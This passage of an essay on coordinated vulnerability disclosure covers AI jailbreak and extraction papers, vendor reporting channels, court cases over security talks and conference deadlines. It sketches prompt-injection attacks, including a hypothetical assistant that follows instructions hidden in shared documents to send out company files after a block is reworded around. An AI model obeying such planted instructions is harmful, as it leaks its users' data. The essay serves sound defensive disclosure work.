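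OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated reminders. McDonald and Bar Or are Microsoft employees, and Microsoft's security response centre helped them contact the other vendors. If Microsoft's own product team heard about the flaw in June, it took at least 93 days to deploy its fix, longer than a strict 90-day deadline would have allowed.

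Disclosure by a paper's authors is rarely more thorough than this. Few academics could match it, because a doctoral student doesn't have a corporate security team to follow up with 11 companies for five months.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested how well models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI kept refusing harmful requests in conversations of up to ten rounds. The models' safeguards failed in four of 15 conversations. Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, notified none of the companies, reasoning that the attacks used well-known ways of framing a request and revealed "no novel technical vulnerability".

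Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts because publishing them could help attackers. That is hard to reconcile with not notifying the vendors, since prompts specific enough to help an attacker would also help the companies whose models were vulnerable to them. The companies can ask for the prompts, as other researchers can, but only if they come across the paper.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reported jailbreaks of models from the same three companies. Rivasseau tried to notify all three and recorded what happened.

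| Company | How Rivasseau reported it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Email to the user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May | No meaningful feedback; one Anthropic researcher, approached directly, agreed to pass on a detailed report |
| OpenAI | Online form on 20 May | Replies within days; support staff forwarded the findings to the teams responsible |
| Google | Gemini's built-in reporting tool, twice on 20 May | None |

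Rivasseau states that the findings will stay private for now to give the companies time to work on the problem. But the paper is public and includes the method, results for each model and some of the output. Only the code is missing. The most likely explanation is that Rivasseau wrote the statement for a conference submission, when only reviewers could see the paper, and didn't revise it before posting the text online. Anyone at the three companies who relied on the statement would have thought they had more time than they did.

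Rivasseau's paper mentions events of 9 June, so it was published no earlier than that date. OpenAI and Google therefore had at least 20 days' notice, and Anthropic had at least 40. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the vendor 60 to 90 days before publication.

A model that Anthropic released on 9 June has a restriction Rivasseau had recommended. Rivasseau would like to think the report helped, but Anthropic may have had other reasons, and Rivasseau quotes nothing from the company that confirms a link.

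### Are the reasons for not notifying any good?

An author has to decide whether to tell the vendor and whether to delay the paper for it. People tend to treat these as one decision. Most of the usual reasons for not telling the vendor are better reasons for not waiting, because an email takes perhaps an hour and needn't delay the paper.

Owiredu-Ashley's reason was that researchers already knew about this class of attack. Whisper Leak tests that reasoning, because its general idea wasn't new either. Other researchers had presented a closely related attack at USENIX Security in 2024, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had added a defence to its AI products in March 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft added a similar defence in 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem. So a vendor can leave its product exposed for more than a year after a type of attack becomes public,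 until somebody notifies the vendor directly.

The argument for not notifying vendors is stronger for jailbreaks, because a company that already tests its models against thousands of them may learn little from four more. But Owiredu-Ashley had results for three current models that could have been reported in three emails, and three of the four successful attacks worked on the first attempt.

Researchers compare attacks using benchmarks, which are published lists of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. The attack is the wording that gets the model to answer a request, so an author can still have something to disclose even if every request on the list is already public.

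*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested an automated search for jailbreaks on three such benchmarks. On one, the search found a successful prompt for each of the 50 requests on each of 36 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The 50 requests have been available to download for years, but to reproduce the attack, the companies would need the prompts that worked on their own models, which they couldn't have downloaded.

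The search stopped as soon as an AI judge rated an answer harmful, and the same judge gave the final score, so a judge with too low a bar for harm would inflate the success rate. Some of the "successful" prompts might do very little, which is a reason to send vendors a few checked examples instead of the whole collection.

A team that attacks a model it trained in its own lab has no vendor to notify. It is harder to know whom to notify about a model with open weights, which other people can download. Lent and colleagues point out that BERT and RoBERTa are still widely used and come from Google and Meta, which can be contacted. For a model from a smaller group, they suggest emailing the original paper's authors or posting on the site that hosts the model.

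If a flaw affects an open-weight model, a private email to the developer is a better first step than a post on the model's download page, which would reveal the flaw to everyone. The email may not achieve much, since the developer may have stopped maintaining the model and can't recall old copies. Waiting 90 days for a fix that nobody intends to make would only delay the warning to users. Open weights are therefore a decent reason to publish quickly, but the developer may be about to train a successor and would probably like to know about the flaw.

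Language researchers like to test an attack on as many models as they can, and Lent and colleagues observe that disclosure doesn't scale in the same way, because someone has to write to each company and answer its questions. This takes work, but one report can cover all of a company's models. Whisper Leak tested 28 models from 11 providers. REPRO tested 36 models, 13 of which belonged to the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok families, so four reports would have covered those 13.

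Lent and colleagues also note that vendors can fix some problems only by retraining the model at great expense. They give the example of LAION-5B, a public collection of images used to train AI models, in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, but companies that had already trained models on it had to choose between retraining them and accepting the risk, and they couldn't make that choice until they knew about the material.

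A partial repair can also be worthwhile. When McDonald and Bar Or tested a defence like the one OpenAI and Microsoft adopted, their attack's score fell from 97.5% to 92.9%, on a scale where 100% means it picks out the target conversations perfectly. Despite the small drop, they judged that the defence probably removed the practical risk from attacks known at the time.

### Do AI vendors accept reports about model behaviour?

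The remaining excuse is that the vendor offers no way to report the problem. Piao and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They took 264 AI vendors from product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for reporting channels on company websites, on bug bounty platforms and in the standard files where websites list security contacts. They also used search engines to check for any they had missed.

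Researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the vendors (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty programme, and most of the rest accepted reports without paying for them or listed a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

Only 8% of the companies that supply the models themselves had no reporting channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws. Among vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel. The lack of a channel is therefore a reasonable excuse for not notifying the vendor of an obscure data-analysis tool, but a weak one for not notifying the large model developers that most attack papers name.

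A vendor with a reporting channel may not want every kind of report. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies listed each type of AI flaw as eligible or ineligible.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its inner details) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
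| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors are most receptive to reports of flaws that expose customers' data or the vendors' own intellectual property. Carlini and colleagues' attack on OpenAI was a form of model extraction, and nearly every policy that mentions model extraction accepts reports of it. Vendors are less receptive to jailbreaks. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Other vendors excluded AI flaws because they expected the behavior, saw no security impact, or found the result too hard to reproduce.

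These counts come from few policies, since only 11 took a position on jailbreaks. They also describe policies as of August 2025, and vendors have been changing them quickly.

A company that excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty usually won't pay for a report of one, but it may still read the report. Some vendors in the study directed ineligible AI reports to another address. Academics whose reward is the publication don't need a bounty, so the exclusion is a poor reason for them to keep quiet, though it is a sign that a quick fix is unlikely.

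Rivasseau's experience shows that an official reporting channel can be hard to use. Piao and colleagues placed Anthropic and Google among the nine vendors most receptive to AI reports. They quoted Anthropic as actively seeking reports about model safety and described a separate Google programme for abuse-related flaws. Less than a year later, Rivasseau reported a jailbreak to individual Anthropic employees, writing that the company had no other route, and contacted Google through a button in Gemini. Perhaps the companies had changed their arrangements, or perhaps Rivasseau missed the right page. But someone who wrote to individual employees was evidently making an effort, so poor signposting seems at least partly to blame.

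Unanswered reports discourage authors from trying again. Piao and colleagues cite Boucher and colleagues, who told several companies about a flaw in their commercial language models and received little response. Most of the companies didn't fix the flaw at the time. Still, an author who has written twice and heard nothing can publish with a clear conscience and show the emails to a reviewer who asks.

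Some authors may stay silent because they are afraid of the vendor, which would be awkward to admit in a paper. When they report an attack, they admit to having carried it out, possibly in breach of the terms of service. Many companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws but in only 18% of the others. An author who has attacked a smaller company's AI product and finds no such promise can ask a coordinating body such as CERT/CC to contact the company.

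## When vendors ask for a talk or paper to be delayed

A vendor that thinks a researcher's planned publication date is too soon can ask for more time, ask the researcher to leave out certain details, press for the talk or paper to be withdrawn, or go to court. In publicly known AI cases, vendors mostly asked for time or smaller changes, and researchers mostly agreed. Disagreements can end in withdrawals or court orders, but the best-known examples are older and concern routers, subway cards, cash machines and cars.

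### More time

A vendor usually asks for more time because its fix isn't finished. In return, it can offer money, public credit and access to its engineers. In May 2026, after someone published six flaws in Windows and its security tools before patches were ready, Microsoft said it pays and publicly credits researchers who coordinate with it. It also called giving attackers working code for unpatched flaws "never justifiable", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures* (2026).

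A vendor can also withhold these rewards. A person who claimed to have found the six flaws alleged that Microsoft had deleted their reporting account, never paid them, and threatened them. Nobody had verified the allegations when the article appeared.

A researcher loses little by agreeing to wait when no event is near. Zenity had no talk coming up when it gave Perplexity extra days in January 2026, and Microsoft's researchers could hold the Whisper Leak paper until November. Google asked the team that had found the Gemini flaws for 90 days at the start, more than five months before DEF CON. None of them lost a speaking slot. A researcher who agrees to the same request three weeks before a talk may lose the slot, and may lose the credit if another group publishes in the meantime.

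AI companies want different terms depending on whether they are receiving a report or sending one. OpenAI wants to agree on a disclosure date for flaws in its own products once it has a sufficient mitigation. Anthropic sets the date itself for flaws it finds in other people's software. From January 2027, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator if nobody answers its report within 15 days, instead of 30. It makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, promising to "work with the vendor on a remediation timeline". Maintainers who have already overrun its old 90-day limit on serious flaws get another 30 days.

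If Anthropic asked an outside researcher for 60 more days, the researcher could fairly point to those 30 days and ask why this flaw is so hard to fix. OpenAI seems more willing to let other developers control the process. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's October 2026 plan for flaws that AI finds, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

Jerry Gamblin, the founder of RogoLabs, suggested to Infosecurity Magazine that disclosure deadlines should range from seven days for critical flaws under attack to a maximum of 90 for less serious ones, with the vendor's responsiveness as the deciding factor. Responsiveness is also a sensible test for extensions, because a vendor that has already tried two repairs will probably make better use of another month than one that hasn't replied.

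An extension also needs an end date. Rivasseau promised to hold back jailbreak findings "for now" so that three AI companies could work on them, although none of the three is known to have asked for a delay. "For now" gives the companies no date to plan a repair around and puts no pressure on them to finish it.

Conferences can help more with papers than with talks. USENIX lets authors embargo a paper, but only until the symposium opens. S&P's chairs can give authors more time to notify a vendor, but that doesn't by itself delay publication. Black Hat can't postpone a Las Vegas talk until October because the conference will be over by then.

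### Leaving out details

A vendor that can't get a later date may ask the researcher to publish less. The clearest AI example is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). By sending a model many queries and analysing the probabilities it returned, the researchers could work out its hidden dimension, a measure of width that usually tracks overall size, and copy its final layer.

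"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the hidden dimension of five OpenAI models. The paper gives the dimension for three older models that OpenAI had since retired. It omits the figure for the two GPT-3.5 Turbo models because OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish it, though OpenAI privately confirmed that their figure was right.

Leaving out the number took very little away from the paper, since readers still learned the method, its cost and that it worked. But the omission didn't protect the number very well. The paper put the cost of finding it at about $200 for one model and $800 for the other, so anyone who could repeat the attack could also recover the number. OpenAI and Google provided stronger protection by changing their services before the paper came out, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Another group had found the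 same weakness independently, so the method would probably have come out anyway.

OpenAI was also in a good position to ask, because Carlini and colleagues had sought its permission before copying any part of its models. They chose those five models because they could get permission for them. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. An independent researcher would find such permission harder to get, and anyone who does get it will find it awkward to refuse a small request later.

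A vendor's request to delay publishing details is much harder to accept when the details are the main result. A paper that says a cipher is weak but leaves out the cipher gives other researchers nothing to check. A conference can reduce the problem by letting reviewers read the full paper in confidence and publishing a shorter version. The reviewers can then vouch for the result, but nobody else can build on it until the full paper is published.

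### Withdrawing the talk

In 2009 Barnaby Jack, a researcher at the network equipment company Juniper Networks, planned to show at Black Hat on 30 July how to make cash machines pay out money. About a month before the talk, Jack asked the organisers to pull it, and it also disappeared from DEF CON's programme. TahawulTech reported that a cash machine maker had threatened legal action. According to iTnews, the maker worried that it couldn't fix the flaw in time.

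According to Risky.Biz's *Juniper Networks Gags "ATM Jackpot" Researcher* (2009), the manufacturer knew about the talk, and Juniper was at first happy for Jack to give it. Juniper then said it was postponing the talk until all affected vendors had "sufficiently addressed the issues". That condition had no deadline, so one slow vendor could have delayed the talk indefinitely.

Jack was able to reschedule the talk by changing jobs. In May 2010, Softpedia (2010) reported that he had left Juniper and was on that summer's Black Hat schedule. The new demonstration covered ATMs made by Triton and Tranax. In *Hacking ATMs*, Schneier (2010) shared an account of how Jack got into a Tranax machine through its remote monitoring feature and installed a malicious program called Scrooge.

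Vendors often find it easier to pressure a researcher's employer than the researcher. The employer has more to lose in a lawsuit, may do business with the vendor, and can order its staff to stay quiet. The researcher then loses a speaking slot that took months to win, and perhaps the job too. The same could happen to someone at a security company that buys AI services from the vendor whose product it has broken.

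If a vendor's legal threats lead a speaker to withdraw from Black Hat, the conference may fill the slot with a session about those threats. In 2007 the security company IOActive withdrew a Black Hat talk on contactless door-entry systems, on legal advice. The Register (2007) reported that a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union would use the slot to discuss the affair.

For *Above the Parapets* (2026), Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas interviewed 36 British and American researchers who had faced legal risk because of their work. One said, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Others kept the flaws they found to themselves because they were afraid to report them. Three said buyers had offered them "life-changing money" for these private collections and their silence. The interviews show that a cancelled talk doesn't always lead to a fix. Park and Thomas chose people who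 had already run into legal trouble, so the interviews can't show how common such trouble is.

Park and Thomas want conferences to adopt explicit policies that separate legal questions from ethical ones, and to stop enforcing any country's laws. Under such a policy, a letter from an AI vendor's lawyers wouldn't by itself be grounds for removing a talk on the vendor's product. The organisers could still remove the talk if they thought it would do too much harm.

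### Court orders

A court can stop a researcher who has refused every other request. Three well-known cases ended very differently for the vendors.

**Cisco and Michael Lynn, Black Hat 2005.** Lynn worked for Internet Security Systems (ISS) and had found a way to take over Cisco routers remotely. ISS supported his talk at first. Black Hat says it received the material two months before the event and that ISS's marketing staff had reviewed the presentation three times. Cisco and ISS then wanted the talk removed. eWeek's *Cisco Tries to Quash Vulnerability Talk at Black Hat* (2005) describes how Cisco got the organisers to physically remove the notes from the conference proceedings. The companies and Black Hat agreed that Lynn would speak on another subject.

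On the morning of 27 July, Lynn resigned from ISS and presented the router research anyway. Cisco and ISS asked a federal court for a restraining order the same day, according to eWeek's *Cisco Files Suit to Gag Researcher, Security Conference* (2005). The case ended almost immediately, when Lynn and Black Hat accepted a permanent injunction against discussing the presentation further, according to an account Schneier shared in *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (2005).

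In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco said it had acted "only as a last resort" and objected to the way Lynn and Black Hat had handled the flaw, not to the discovery. But the injunction came too late to keep the material private. Tech Monitor (2005) reported that the slides were on several busy websites less than a day later. They included the names of pieces of router code that Lynn had chosen to leave out on stage, so the public got more detail than the audience had.

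Black Hat's organiser later wrote that it had tried to accommodate the companies and couldn't fully evaluate their legal claims while running a conference. That is a fair excuse, but it also shows why late legal threats work so well on organisers, who have a few hours to decide and to whom removing some pages looks safer than defending a lawsuit.

Three MIT students planned a talk for DEF CON 2008 on breaking the fare cards used on the Boston subway. They met with the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority on 5 August, days before the conference. The Digital Media Law Project says they refused to hand over their presentation but agreed to write a three-page summary of the flaws. They also removed a mention of "free subway rides for life" from the talk's description.

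The authority sued on 8 August. The next day, a Saturday, a judge barred the students from providing information or code that would help anyone "in any material way" to attack the authority's security, according to JOLT Digest's *MBTA v. Anderson* (2008). The students had lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, according to the *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on Aug. 9, 2008* (2008). They still couldn't get the order overturned in time to speak.

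In their *Reply to Opposition to Motion for Reconsideration of Temporary Restraining Order* (2008), the students argued that the authority hadn't shown how their speech could be illegal, let alone justified a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. On 19 August a judge lifted the temporary restraining order and refused to silence the students for the five months that the authority wanted for its repairs, according to Claburn's *Judge Lifts Gag Order On Student Subway Hackers* (2008).

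The students had won the argument, but by then DEF CON was over and they had missed their talk. Even a ten-day order is long enough to cancel a talk that has only one date. The authority gained little from the order, because the court documents it filed to request it were public and contained enough detail to repeat the attack, as The Tech (2008) reported.

**Volkswagen and USENIX Security 2013.** Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege had broken Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that is meant to stop thieves from starting a car without its key. Verdult and Garcia (2015), *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*, says that the researchers told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, about nine months before the conference. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* says that they told Volkswagen, which used the chip, only shortly before the conference. Both accounts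 can be true, and together they show the danger of notifying the supplier of a faulty part but not the companies that build products with it.

Volkswagen first asked the researchers to remove the secret codes from the paper. They refused because they thought the public had a right to see the weaknesses. Volkswagen then went to the High Court in London, where the judge found that Volkswagen or Thales, which had developed the algorithm, would probably win at trial. The judge also weighed academic freedom against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", and on 25 June 2013 decided in favour of security.

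The order covered the authors, their institutions and anyone who helped them publish the key sections. Satter (2013), in *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack*, reported that the University of Birmingham, where Garcia worked, said it would "defer publication" while it took legal advice. The authors withdrew the paper, but USENIX let Verdult keep the talk slot. The talk couldn't cover the "technical core" of the work, according to its notice (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2013, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*). Communications of the ACM reported that Verdult wasn't allowed to say anything about the flaw in the algorithm.

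USENIX published the paper two years later in a supplement to the 2013 proceedings and gave the authors a special evening session on 12 August 2015. King and Henderson (2015) wrote in *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair* that the work was still important.

The two-year delay probably kept useful instructions from some thieves. But it couldn't fix the cars already on the road, because the most powerful of the three attacks exploited the cipher's design. Owners could block one of the other attacks by locking the memory of their key fobs, but they had no reason to do that until they knew about the attack. Verdult and Garcia had also found the supposedly secret cipher in car-key programming software that anyone could buy.

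Volkswagen succeeded where Cisco and the Boston authority failed, mainly because it went to court weeks before the conference, while the details were still private. Cisco sued after the audience had heard the talk. The Boston authority sued in time but put the details in its own court papers.

An AI vendor might find Volkswagen's approach hard to copy, because that case rested on the secrecy of an algorithm. A prompt injection usually shows that the product follows strangers' instructions, without revealing any of the vendor's secrets. A vendor would probably have a better claim against a paper that published a stolen part of its model, which may be one reason Carlini and colleagues asked permission first.

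### Why disputes over AI talks are hard to find

Public accounts of AI flaws from 2024 to 2026 include several agreed delays and hardly any public disputes over a date. Zenity and Salesforce argued in public, but about whether Salesforce had fixed the flaw. Some researchers also report that the vendor approved their paper. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes attacks that remove a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, which is extra training on a customer's own data. The researchers told OpenAI about the attacks on 17 January 2025 and received a bounty 35 days later. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic both "gave us permission to publish".

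If authors ask the vendor for permission and won't publish without it, the vendor can delay the paper just by not answering. Neither company seems to have used that power here. Conference rules like S&P's require authors to tell the vendor about a flaw but don't require its approval.

Private negotiation would leave a record like this even if vendors and researchers often disagreed. A researcher who agrees to wait another month has little reason to write about it, and a paper has little room to discuss it. IEEE Security & Privacy's *Call For Papers* (2026), for a special issue of the magazine, invites researchers to describe their experiences with coordinated disclosure. It says the difficulties of getting real systems fixed "often go beyond what would typically be presented in a research paper". One of the guest editors works at Microsoft's security response centre.

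A withdrawn talk leaves even less of a public record. If a speaker pulls out before the conference announces its programme, outsiders don't know that a talk was planned. Reporters found out about Lynn's and Jack's talks because both were already on the schedule.

Legal threats are easier to count than polite requests for a delay. Volunteers keep a public list called *Security Research Threats*, which includes the case of four students who were arrested after reporting flaws in a student timetabling app and offering a 90-day disclosure window. Nobody seems to keep a similar list of vendors who asked for more time. The shortage of known disputes over AI flaws is therefore weak evidence that vendors and researchers get along. It is somewhat better evidence that AI vendors rarely sue researchers, since lawsuits are public and journalists would be keen to report one.

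### Moving a talk and moving a paper

A speaker usually can't change the date of a talk but can change its content until the last minute. Lynn left out code names on the day, and Verdult gave a talk without its main result. To postpone a talk, the speaker has to find another event that will accept it, and Jack waited a year for one.

With a paper, the date is easier to change than the content. Authors can hold a preprint for another month without asking anyone, and in 2015 USENIX published an accepted paper two years late. But authors can't easily cut the central method after reviewers have accepted the paper because of it. Once the paper is online, anyone may have saved a copy, so moving the date no longer helps.

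A vendor should ask a speaker to cut material from a talk, but ask an author to delay the paper, and make that request early. At S&P, a request made after the camera-ready deadline is probably too late.

### A negotiation three weeks before a talk

Suppose a researcher finds that an AI assistant follows instructions hidden in shared documents, so an attacker can make it send them a company's files. The researcher tells the vendor on 1 May and mentions a talk on 6 August, which gives the vendor 97 days' notice. The conference has already published an abstract that names the assistant but doesn't mention shared documents.

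On 16 July, three weeks before the talk, the vendor asks for 60 more days. It has blocked the attack in the original report, but the researcher got around the block by rewording the instructions. The vendor now wants to require confirmation before the assistant sends anything outside the company, a change that affects many customers.

The researcher should first find out when the 60 days start. If they run from the day of the request, they end on 14 September. If they run from the talk, they end on 5 October, 157 days after the report. Suppose the vendor means 5 October.

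| | Users | Vendor | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full talk on 6 August** | Can protect themselves at once, but attackers have a working method for up to 60 days before the fix | Has 21 days to find a stopgap | Keeps the slot and the credit; may lose a bounty and some goodwill |
| **Talk on 6 August without the method** | Learn that the assistant can leak files and can limit what it may open; attackers have to find the method themselves | Gets most of the time it wanted, but more people will be looking for the flaw | Keeps the slot with a weaker talk; another group may publish the method first |
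| **Withdrawal** | Learn nothing before October; safe only if nobody else finds the flaw | Gets the full 60 days with no public pressure | Loses the slot and has to find another event |

Withdrawing the talk would hurt the researcher more than a 60-day delay suggests. If the conference is Black Hat in 2026, the next event on its calendar with an open call is in London. That call closes on 22 July, six days after the vendor's request, and the talks don't begin until 9 December. The vendor asked for a date in October, but the researcher would have to wait until December, and the London board might not accept the talk.

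The researcher's best answer is probably to offer to give the talk without the method if the vendor puts a stopgap in place by 6 August. For example, the vendor could stop the assistant from sending anything out while it is reading a shared document. Because the assistant is a hosted service, the vendor can do this for everyone at once, even if some customers complain. Under this offer, the researcher would publish the method on 5 October, or earlier if the full fix is ready or attackers start using the flaw.

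This works only if the talk keeps the method private. The speaker can't mention shared documents, show the screen during the demonstration or answer audience questions about how the method works. If the published abstract had mentioned shared documents, cutting the slides would protect users much less, and the stopgap would matter more than what the speaker left out.

If the vendor refuses to provide a stopgap, the case for the full talk becomes much stronger. The vendor would be asking users to carry the risk for 60 days so that it could avoid annoying some of them. Before giving the talk, the researcher could still ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to step in, and three weeks is enough time to try. Withdrawing the talk makes sense if even a vague version would reveal the method, the harm would be severe, and the vendor can't switch the feature off. That combination should be rare for a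 hosted assistant.

The vendor may also miss the 5 October date. The conference will be over by then, but the researcher can publish the method just as well in a blog post. Both sides should put the date in writing in July, while the vendor still wants the researcher to agree to a delay.

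## Arguments for and against using a conference date as the deadline

Supporters of using a conference date argue that it gets users a fix sooner. Vendors repair a flaw sooner when they are sure it will become public on a particular day, and a scheduled talk makes them surer than a researcher's own threat would, because the researcher loses something by moving the talk. Critics answer that the date is set without regard to how hard the flaw is to fix, that vendors receive many findings in the same weeks, and that researchers are tempted to hold back a report or publication until the conference.

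### Do vendors act sooner when publication is certain?

The best-known study, by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), found that disclosure makes vendors release patches faster. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites an estimate that immediate disclosure leads to a fix 35 days sooner.

The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed 2001 to 2003 data shared by Arora and colleagues. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The blogger suspected that people report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to fix than publicly disclosed ones.

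That conclusion seems backwards. The model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so its positive coefficient for private disclosure means faster patches. Severe flaws also get a positive coefficient, and vendors presumably don't fix those more slowly. At average severity, the coefficients imply that private reports got faster patches in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones in 2003. The blogger also says the model fits the data very poorly, so the reanalysis is weak evidence either way.

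Those data come from comparing flaws that were public with flaws that weren't, but a deadline works through the threat of publication. In *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011) tested the effect of that threat at the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. On 4 August 2010, ZDI announced that it would publish flaws after six months even if the vendor had no patch. McQueen and colleagues compared flaws reported in an 87-day period that began about nine months before the announcement with flaws reported in the 87 days after it.

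| | Before the deadline policy | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 56 | 81 |
| Median days in the vendor's queue | 190 | 118 |
| Took more than six months | 51.8% | 25.9% |
| Announced without a patch | 1 | 12 |

The share of slow repairs halved, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). But ZDI announced 12 of the later flaws (15%) without a patch, compared with 2% of the earlier ones. The deadline therefore had a downside for the people whose software contained those 12 flaws.

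The study had no comparison group, and vendors may have been getting faster anyway. Schoen (2022) found that vendors took an average of 67 days to fix bugs that Project Zero reported in 2019, but 52 days for those it reported in 2021. Project Zero's deadline was 90 days throughout, so a change in deadline can't explain the drop. Schoen suggests that vendors had become used to deadlines, but warns that the team may have looked at different products.

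Publication doesn't guarantee a quick fix either. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,000 vulnerabilities in which 26% remained unpatched 30 days after disclosure. It also cites a study of Python packages in which 41% of flaws were fixed only after disclosure, with a median delay of two months.

Better evidence would need the report, fix and publication dates of many flaws, but *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) notes that vendors and coordinators seldom publish those dates. Known dates are also hard to interpret, because publication often waits for the fix. In 78% of the cases in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the vendor fixed the flaw and then disclosed it an average of 17 days later.

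On balance, the premise holds for many vendors. The ZDI result is the best evidence for it, and it concerns a policy deadline.

### How far this carries over to hosted services

Most of this evidence is about software that users install, where much of the delay comes after programmers have written the fix. For the three open-source browsers where Schoen could separate the two stages, developers took an average of 9 days to write a patch and another 37 to release it. A hosted service can skip most of the second stage, so there is less delay for a deadline to remove.

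But a company that can deploy a fix quickly may still be slow to start work on one. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) examined reports of cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets attackers run code in a visitor's browser. Website owners took over seven months on average to fix the flaws, although they could change their own sites at any time.

A scheduled talk may get a vendor to prioritise a report it has neglected, but it doesn't make a difficult flaw easier to fix. In the AI cases from 2025 and 2026, vendors repaired ordinary coding mistakes in days or weeks, while most prompt injections took two to four months. A talk won't produce a reliable defence against prompt injection, though it may persuade the vendor to switch off a risky feature while it looks for one.

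### Is a talk more credible than a threat?

A vendor takes a conference date seriously because it knows that a speaker who grants an extra week just before the conference loses the slot. A researcher who threatens to publish on day 90 can always grant another week, and a vendor that expects this has less reason to hurry.

However, an organisation can become just as credible by carrying out its threats. In the days around its first deadline in February 2011, ZDI announced 16 flaws that had no patches. After that, vendors had little reason to doubt its threats. A talk adds the most credibility for someone without a track record, such as a doctoral student with a single finding.

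A talk is hard to move even when moving it would be the right thing to do. ZDI let nine flaws in the later group run into a seventh month, and all nine came out with patches. Zenity gave Perplexity extra time after its first repair failed. A speaker in Zenity's position would have had to reveal an unfixed flaw or give up the talk.

Defenders of conference deadlines can reply that a speaker has a third choice, which is to leave out the method. But if the vendor expects the speaker to cut the method when asked, the talk is hardly more threatening than an ordinary deadline. Defenders therefore can't count both the firm date and the flexible content as full advantages.

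Pwn2Own, a hacking contest at the CanSecWest conference, suggests that a public event can push a vendor to fix a flaw quickly. Contestants break into products in front of an audience, and the vendors then have to repair them. After someone broke into Firefox in 2009, the fix took 11 days. A Mozilla security manager had wanted to add it to a release that was already closed to changes, because the bug was "high profile".

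McQueen and colleagues identified 15 such flaws from 2007 to 2010. Vendors fixed a third of them within 45 days, compared with about 15% of ZDI's flaws in general. But five were still unfixed after at least 310 days, and 67% were fixed within six months, about the same as the 64% for ZDI's other flaws. Publicity seems to have sped up only some of the repairs. The sample is small, and the contest embarrassed vendors without setting a date for publishing the details, so these results are only a rough guide to how a talk would affect repairs.

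### The date ignores how hard the fix is

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a planner who decides how long a vendor should get to patch a flaw, knowing that the decision affects both the speed and the quality of the patch. When a conference date is the deadline, no one decides how much time the vendor should get.

Policy deadlines ignore difficulty as well. Project Zero gave every vendor 90 days, though vendors' average fix times ranged from 25 days for Linux to 109 for Oracle. Critics of event deadlines can answer that a policy at least gives everyone the same minimum. Project Zero also used to allow 14 more days when a fix was nearly ready, and 10% of the fixes that Schoen counted arrived in those extra days. With an event deadline, a vendor may get six months for a simple flaw reported in February and seven weeks for a difficult one reported in June.

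This objection is weaker now that Project Zero has given up most of its flexibility, but it remains strong for late reports. A vendor with too little time may also release a poor patch. TechTarget reported that ZDI staff had complained about "placebo" patches, which don't properly fix the flaw. It's unclear how many of them were rushed, since vendors also release bad patches when they have no deadline.

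### Many findings arrive in the same weeks

Deadlines set by a disclosure policy are spread through the year because reports arrive throughout the year. Deadlines tied to Black Hat and DEF CON all fall in the same week of August, so a vendor with six AI products may have to finish several repairs at once. The engineers who understand one prompt injection are probably the ones it needs to fix the others.

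Maintainers of DNS software have received more reports than their staff can keep up with, though the increase came from AI tools and not from a conference. ISC, which maintains the widely used BIND server, said in *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026) that it was triaging reports at more than ten times the historic rate. *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026) said that fewer than 10% of the BIND reports were valid vulnerabilities, and that only a handful of people were doing the work. New features were delayed, and users got less detail about workarounds.

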